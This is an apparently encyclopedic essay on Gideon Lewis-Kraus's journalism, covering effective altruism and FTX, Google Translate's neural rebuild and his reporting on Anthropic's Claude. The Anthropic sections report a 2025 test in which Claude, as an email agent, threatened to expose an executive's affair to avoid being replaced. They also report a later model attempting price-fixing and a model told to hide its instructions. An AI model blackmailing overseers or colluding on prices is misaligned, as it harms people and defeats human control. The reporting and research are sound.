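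Effective altruists on their own forum mostly liked the profile. One called it neither hagiography nor a hit piece. An admirer who wrote a longer review thought it avoided the usual unfair attacks on utilitarianism, but objected to gossipy details that might put people at risk, such as the names of girlfriends and buildings. Lewis-Kraus had also cited Engels's work in a mill to support Marx as an example of an alternative to benevolent capitalism. The reviewer corrected him, pointing out that Engels became part-owner of the mill.

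The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) thought the press had been much too kind. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* lists the profile as part of a "blitz of largely positive media attention" for MacAskill's book, along with a *Time* cover story and an appearance on *The Daily Show*. The description fits the campaign better than the profile, which gave a good deal of space to the movement's critics. Crary's deeper objection is that effective altruists measure wellbeing from an abstract viewpoint that hides injustice. She argues that billionaires like the result because it leaves unquestioned how they got rich. On this view the turn to AI made a bad method worse, since the number of possible future people can outweigh almost any suffering today. Lewis-Kraus raised the question of donors' influence, but mainly as a threat to the movement's good intentions, whereas Crary thought the philosophy was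 flawed from the beginning.

### What the leaders had reason to know

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Lewis-Kraus soon published a follow-up about whether the movement's leaders were complicit. Someone had shown him messages from a private Slack channel for senior effective altruists. That July, a contributor to the channel had passed on a remark from a government official who had been investigating Bankman-Fried. The contributor added that Bankman-Fried was known in some circles as "someone who regularly breaks laws to make money", and called this a public-relations risk.

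The warning was vague and didn't mention missing customer money, so a reader could have attributed it to crypto's rough reputation. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he didn't recall seeing it, and that if there was a fraud he'd had no clue. Crary notes that effective altruists had also raised alarms about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Members of the forum pointed to 2018, when many employees left his trading firm, Alameda. Meanwhile, MacAskill had been telling interviewers about Bankman-Fried's modest habits, such as driving a Corolla and living with nine roommates, without mentioning the luxury apartment in the Bahamas. MacAskill said this had been his honest impression.

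Lewis-Kraus concluded that the leaders had been no more careless than the venture capitalists who backed FTX, but had thought themselves exceptional. His best evidence was a complaint about a profile he had written, which Rob Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, had posted on the Slack channel. Wiblin wrote that magazine writers care about personalities and who said what, and never ask whether somebody's ideas are true and important. He thought this was bad for the movement because "our great virtue is being right".

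Lewis-Kraus doesn't say whether longtermism is true, so Wiblin had a point, and Crary might agree with it from the other side of the debate. But by November the gossip Wiblin disdained, about who trusted whom and who was paying, had turned out to matter a great deal. Bankman-Fried's foundation, which MacAskill advised, had promised more than $28 million to the movement's main institutions.

Some members of the forum were angrier about the leak than about the messages. One said it would make people afraid to talk honestly in private. Another member asked whether these critics would also have objected to a leak about customers' money, which might have saved billions. Others disputed the charge of exceptionalism, saying that effective altruists constantly criticize themselves. A member replied that people who aim at perfection can still think they are better than everyone else.

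Before the trial, McBain (2023) asked in *The philosopher and the crypto king* whether Bankman-Fried had gambled with other people's money in order to do the most good. Lewis-Kraus reported from the courtroom that autumn. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Lewis-Kraus had not accused them of knowing, but he complained that they had reason to ask questions and a financial incentive, worth millions of dollars, not to.

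## Reporting on technology companies and artificial intelligence

Lewis-Kraus reported on founders trying to raise money long before he attended Bankman-Fried's trial. *No Exit* (Lewis-Kraus, 2014) follows Nick Edwards and Chris Monberg, the founders of a San Francisco start-up called Boomtrain, as they try to persuade investors to back them before their cash runs out. Boomtrain's software recommended articles to a website's readers. The piece ran in *Wired* in April 2014, and a 48-page version sold on Kindle for two dollars.

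In Silicon Valley, an "exit" is when founders sell their company or list it on the stock market and get paid. Most never reach it, and unlike investors, who can spread their bets over dozens of start-ups, founders have only one. In Kadin2048's *No Exit* (2014), a discussion thread about the article on MetaFilter, one commenter felt great about a modest career in a large Midwestern city and a house with a room of one's own after reading it. Boomtrain did find investors, and the marketing company Zeta Global bought it in 2017.

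He later wrote about Tezos, a cryptocurrency project whose founders raised $232 million and then fought over who controlled it. He also wrote about the shared-office company WeWork, a few months before its attempt to go public collapsed.

### The Great A.I. Awakening

*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist in Tokyo, noticed in November 2016 that Google Translate had suddenly become much better. Rekimoto translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese and had Google translate it back into English. The article prints the result beside Hemingway's original and the version Google would have produced a day earlier.

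| Version | The leopard |
|---|---|
| Hemingway | "No one has explained what the leopard was seeking at that altitude." |
| Google, a day earlier | "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude …" |
| Google, new system | "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude." |

A missing "the" is the only sign that a machine translated the passage. The test was a little easy, since Rekimoto had translated the Japanese from Hemingway's English, and it may have been easier to turn back into English than a Japanese novelist's prose. But the old system had the same advantage and translated the passage badly.

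The article appeared in the *New York Times Magazine* that December, after Lewis-Kraus had spent months visiting Google. He describes it as three overlapping stories. The first covers the nine months it took to rebuild Translate, and the second covers the five years of Google Brain, the research group behind the change. The third covers the seven decades in which scientists had worked on neural networks, mostly without success.

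The longest story begins in 1943, when researchers showed that simple artificial neurons could carry out basic logic. But most people in AI preferred to write rules instead. To translate English into Japanese, they would give a computer the grammar and dictionary of each language. Rules worked well for chess and mathematics, but languages have about as many exceptions as rules. A rule-based translation program is liable to turn a "minister of agriculture" into a "priest of farming".

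A neural network starts without rules of this kind. It consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections of different strengths. To train one to recognize cats, engineers feed in a photograph as a list of numbers, pass the numbers through the layers, and compare the network's answer with the correct label. Then they adjust the connections slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with many more photographs. Lewis-Kraus compares the units to voters who each hold cards for cat, dog, spider monkey, spoon and defibrillator. If a voter was right about a cat, their vote counts double the next time they vote for one.

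The voters help explain why a network has to be big. To show how engineers correct one with many layers, he imagines telling a child to take a green ball through door 3 and put it in Box A. The child takes a red ball through door 2 and puts it in Box B. Repeating the instruction doesn't help, because the child doesn't know which step went wrong. By the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, and a few others had a method for tracing an error back through the layers and working out how much each connection had contributed. It was the right idea, but nobody yet had enough data or computing power to make it work well, and most computer scientists went back to thinking of Hinton as a crank.

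Google had plenty of both. In 2011 Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, ran into the Stanford professor Andrew Ng in an office kitchen and heard about his experiments with neural networks. Their group became Google Brain. It became known for a network of more than a billion connections that processed millions of unlabeled stills from YouTube videos and came to respond strongly to cats' faces. Hinton joined, planning to stay three months, and Google had to hire him as an intern for contractual reasons.

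In February 2016, Dean and his colleague Greg Corrado cornered Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, over lunch. They wanted to replace code that hundreds of engineers had written over ten years. Hughes guessed that it would take three years, and Dean said they could do it by the end of the year. The old system cut sentences into fragments and translated each one without reference to the one before. The new one would process a whole sentence at once. It represented each word as a list of about a thousand numbers, based on how people use the word, so that related words had related numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave the same result as subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man".

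A month later the team compared the two systems on English and French using BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Engineers considered a gain of one point very good and two outstanding, and the new system scored seven points higher than the old one. Human judges, who marked sentences from zero to six, gave it 0.4 points more on average. The old system had improved by about that much over its entire lifetime, which seems to be the basis for the article's statement that Google matched all those gains overnight.

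The new system was also far too slow, taking ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. Hughes and Mike Schuster, who led the project, asked for 2,000 more processors and got them in ten days. They also moved the work to a new chip that Google had designed for fast, rough arithmetic. One day a model began dropping every number, for no apparent reason. But by November the new system was handling much of the traffic on a service that translated 140 billion words a day for more than 500 million monthly users.

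The first headlines called Google's translations indistinguishable from people's, which annoyed Schuster. His team had tried to say that the translations were much better than before but not as good as a human translator's.

### Was it a revolution?

In *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Yarden Katz (2017), a researcher at Harvard Medical School, cites Lewis-Kraus's article in passing as an example of a story common in newspapers, that AI had failed for decades until better computing revived it. Katz thought the press had misunderstood this comeback and that technology companies had manufactured it. After promoting "big data" for years, the companies hired the academics who analyzed it and began calling the work AI. Katz counted uses of both terms in journals and newspapers and found that "artificial intelligence" rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had already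 caught on.

Katz was right that the label was elastic and suited the companies. Lewis-Kraus had made a similar point, writing that people use the phrase "artificial intelligence" as if its meaning were obvious, and that the most important thing happening in Silicon Valley was institution-building and "the consolidation of power". But Katz's argument that there was no revolution behind the new name has not held up. Companies had long sold big data without any comparable change, whereas the methods that Lewis-Kraus watched at Google led within a few years to large language models. By early 2026, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic could tell him that the share of code he wrote himself had dropped from 100 percent to zero in six months.

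In 2016 Lewis-Kraus mistakenly told readers not to worry that an AI built to make paper clips might one day treat people like ants. "This just isn't how they work," he wrote, adding that the greatest danger for the moment was biased data. That was a fair description of translation software, but ten years later he was writing about models that had blackmailed an executive in tests.

### Inside Anthropic

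On Lewis-Kraus's first day at Google, Corrado told him that AI was about what a machine "does", not what it "knows" or "understands". At Anthropic he met researchers who study what goes on inside the machine. His article *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either* came out in *The New Yorker* in February 2026.

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Lewis-Kraus calls it "a monumental pile of small numbers". The model turns words into numbers, does arithmetic on them and turns the results back into words. Training sets the numbers inside the model, so engineers don't choose them and can't simply look up what each one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out.

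Lewis-Kraus first visited Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in May 2025. He had been at Google often enough to notice the parking lot filling up, but Anthropic kept visitors to two of its ten floors and had him escorted even to the bathroom. He could see mostly what the company was willing to show him, though its employees were frank about their worries. In NPR's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he told the radio host Tonya Mosley that almost everyone there thought the whole industry was moving too fast, and that some said it should slow down or even stop. In StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?*, a transcript of his interview on a *New Yorker* podcast, he answered "No. No. No." when asked whether Anthropic felt in control of what it was building.

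The funniest part of the article describes Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude some money and told it to run a small lunchroom fridge as a shop at a profit. Claude could research products, set prices and write to suppliers. People from Andon Labs, an AI-safety company, restocked the shelves and received the messages to suppliers first, though Claude had no way to tell. Employees placed orders by chat. Claude refused their requests for meth and medieval weapons but accepted discount codes they had made up. It turned down a hundred dollars for a fifteen-dollar six-pack, and it kept charging three dollars for Coke Zero beside a fridge where the same drink was free. One day in April 2025, it sold tungsten cubes so cheaply that the shop lost 17 percent of its value. During a quarrel over late orders, it wrote that it had visited Andon's headquarters at 742 Evergreen Terrace,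 the Simpsons' fictional address.

After the article went to press, Anthropic tried a newer model, Opus 4.6, on the same kind of task. Lewis-Kraus told NPR that it was a vastly better manager but much less ethical, and that it tried to fix prices with other vendors. Anthropic has since replaced that model too. The story about the tungsten cubes dates from early 2025 and is not a guide to what Claude can do now.

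### Not knowing

Lewis-Kraus takes his position on these systems from Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University. She describes "fanboys", who believe that language models are intelligent and perhaps conscious, and "curmudgeons", who say there is nothing there. She suggests that it is also O.K. "to not know". That position is more useful when somebody is trying to find out, and much of the article is about people trying to do so.

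The mathematician Joshua Batson gave Claude secret instructions to steer every conversation to bananas and never admit why. He then asked about quantum mechanics, and Claude compared it to a banana that might be ripe or unripe until you open it. When Batson asked about the banana, Claude wrote that it didn't know where that had come from, and later that it was coughing nervously. Batson had a tool that showed which associations were active inside the model as it wrote, and he found performance and play as well as anxiety. The model seemed to be processing the exchange as a game, although its replies read like lies.

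Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist on the same team, interferes with the model directly. While it is processing something about the Eiffel Tower, he adds the internal pattern for cheese. Earlier models would start writing about cheese and, when he asked why, make up a reason based on the conversation so far. More recent ones could sometimes report that something odd was happening inside them. When Lindsey added the idea of an imminent shutdown and asked one how it felt, it described "standing at the edge of a great unknown". Lindsey, a skeptic about these systems, found this spooky. But in the results he published in October 2025, the best model detected the interference only about one time in five. Scientific American reported that neither he nor Batson is convinced that Claude is conscious.

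Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, praised Lewis-Kraus for an "often legitimately funny" tour of the subject. Rusty Foster, who writes the newsletter Today in Tabs, also recommended the article but attacked its premise that language models are black boxes. He argued that people understand them perfectly well, since the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written a complete one in 200 lines of code.

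This confuses the code with the numbers that training produces. Karpathy's 200 lines train a model and run it, but they don't explain those numbers, which are the black box and run to many billions in a model like Claude. Lindsey told Scientific American that it was hard to chart even why a model knows that 2 + 3 = 5. Batson had been more hopeful in March 2025, when he told Fortune (2025) that in another year or two researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do. Lewis-Kraus's headline appeared nearly a year after that interview.

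Foster's argument about how children learn is stronger. Lewis-Kraus had written that if a language model can bootstrap its way to mastery of language, we can't rule out that we are doing the same thing. Foster replies that his three children each learned what a cat was from half a dozen pictures at most, while a network needs vastly more, so children must be learning in some other way, even if they end up with something similar. He also objects that Lewis-Kraus quotes ChatGPT's opinion of Claude as a source and describes Claude as "dumbfounded". He's right about the second example at least, because only something with feelings can be dumbfounded, and the article is supposed to leave open whether Claude has any.

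A writer on the blog Live in the Future had almost the opposite complaint, that Lewis-Kraus had buried the most alarming experiments under thousands of words about tungsten cubes, and that "we don't know" had become an excuse for not drawing conclusions.

### Models as actors

Lewis-Kraus did draw one important conclusion, telling NPR that he had learned to think of the models as role players. Given a part and some background, he said, a model will improvise, picking up very small cues about what kind of scene it is in. This theory may appeal to him because he is a former book critic, but it does explain the bananas. He said a model doesn't have to be conscious to improvise this way, only "a very good reader and replicator of genre conventions".

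It also explains why Anthropic employs a philosopher, Amanda Askell, to write a long description of the character Claude should play. As an example of the result, Lewis-Kraus told Mosley about a man who posed as a seven-year-old and asked several chatbots which farm his sick dog had gone to. ChatGPT told him bluntly that the dog was dead, while Claude sympathized and suggested he talk to his parents.

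In a notorious 2025 test, researchers made Claude the email agent of a fictional company. It came across messages showing that a new executive planned to replace it with another model and was having an affair with the boss's wife. Claude could not reach anyone else in charge. In many runs, it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the replacement.

Some people dismissed the experiment as a marketing ploy. Lewis-Kraus replied that it really happened, and that Anthropic deserved applause for publishing it when the company wants businesses to let Claude read their email. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the result was fake, but a weaker one to the charge of marketing, because a true result can still be good publicity for a company that sells itself as more careful than its rivals.

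Lewis-Kraus gave more weight to the objection that the plot resembled a hokey corporate thriller, so Claude may simply have supplied the expected next scene. Anthropic agreed that this was possible but still found it worrying, because a model that continues stories can do real harm once it has access to real email. A pseudonymous critic, hoping to show that the hokey plot caused the blackmail, then made the test much more realistic, but Claude blackmailed just as often. So the plot's hokeyness can't fully explain the behavior, although the realistic version was still a test, and Anthropic has since replaced the models involved. Lewis-Kraus added that a model can drift out of its role after a very long conversation and begin to behave inexplicably.

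### The Pentagon

In March 2026 Lewis-Kraus wrote about Anthropic again, covering its dispute with the Pentagon. When he spoke to NPR in February, the Pentagon was already considering cutting ties with the company because it would not allow some military uses of Claude. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported that Claude played a part in the US operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lewis-Kraus said that Anthropic's contracts ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that the company seemed not to have known about the raid.

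He saw this as a problem for how Anthropic justifies building a technology it considers dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks about a "race to the top", in which customers will prefer Anthropic's systems if it can show that they are safer, and competitors will then have to improve. This theory depends on customers who want restrictions. Lewis-Kraus doubted that Amodei had accounted for the US government, a very large customer that had shown little interest in such a race and wanted restrictions removed.

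### Poems, novels and pirated books

Lewis-Kraus began the story expecting models to be good at code, because code, unlike poetry, is highly structured and either works or doesn't. He hoped to finish it believing that ambiguous, imaginative work was beyond the reach of pattern matching. In February 2026, he told NPR that he still hoped so, but that his confidence had "certainly been shaken" and he could no longer rule out that models would manage it. The models he had in mind are no longer the best ones.

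Mosley also asked him about a romance novelist who had used Claude to publish more than 200 novels in a year, and about authors whose books Anthropic had used without permission. He said he had not talked about this much with people at the company, partly because he didn't get "all that worked up about" it. His own book was in the class-action settlement, and he said he would happily take the money. He added that the judge had ruled the practice fair use because the model generalizes from books and doesn't just repeat them.

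Lewis-Kraus and Mosley both conflated training a model on books with pirating them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded millions of other books from pirate sites to build a library, and Alsup did not excuse that. Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The money Lewis-Kraus expects is for a pirated copy, and authors get nothing for the training itself. Alsup is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

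*The New Yorker*'s newsletter ran an excerpt from Lewis-Kraus's article with an introductory note that quoted him as saying of Anthropic's staff, "With very few exceptions, I found them to be people of integrity." An academic author, commenting under the excerpt, was perplexed that he could say this when such a long article never mentioned the case, and asked when writers would get a hearing.

The complaint about the omission is fair. Decent people can work for a company that pirated books, so his impression of them may well be accurate. But he was explaining what Claude is, and Claude is made partly from those books. He said he asked little about the subject because it didn't bother him. That is easier for a writer with one memoir in the settlement and a job at *The New Yorker*. The commenter said that Anthropic had taken nine books, only one of which qualified for the settlement, and that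 it might bring in a few dollars after the publisher's cut.
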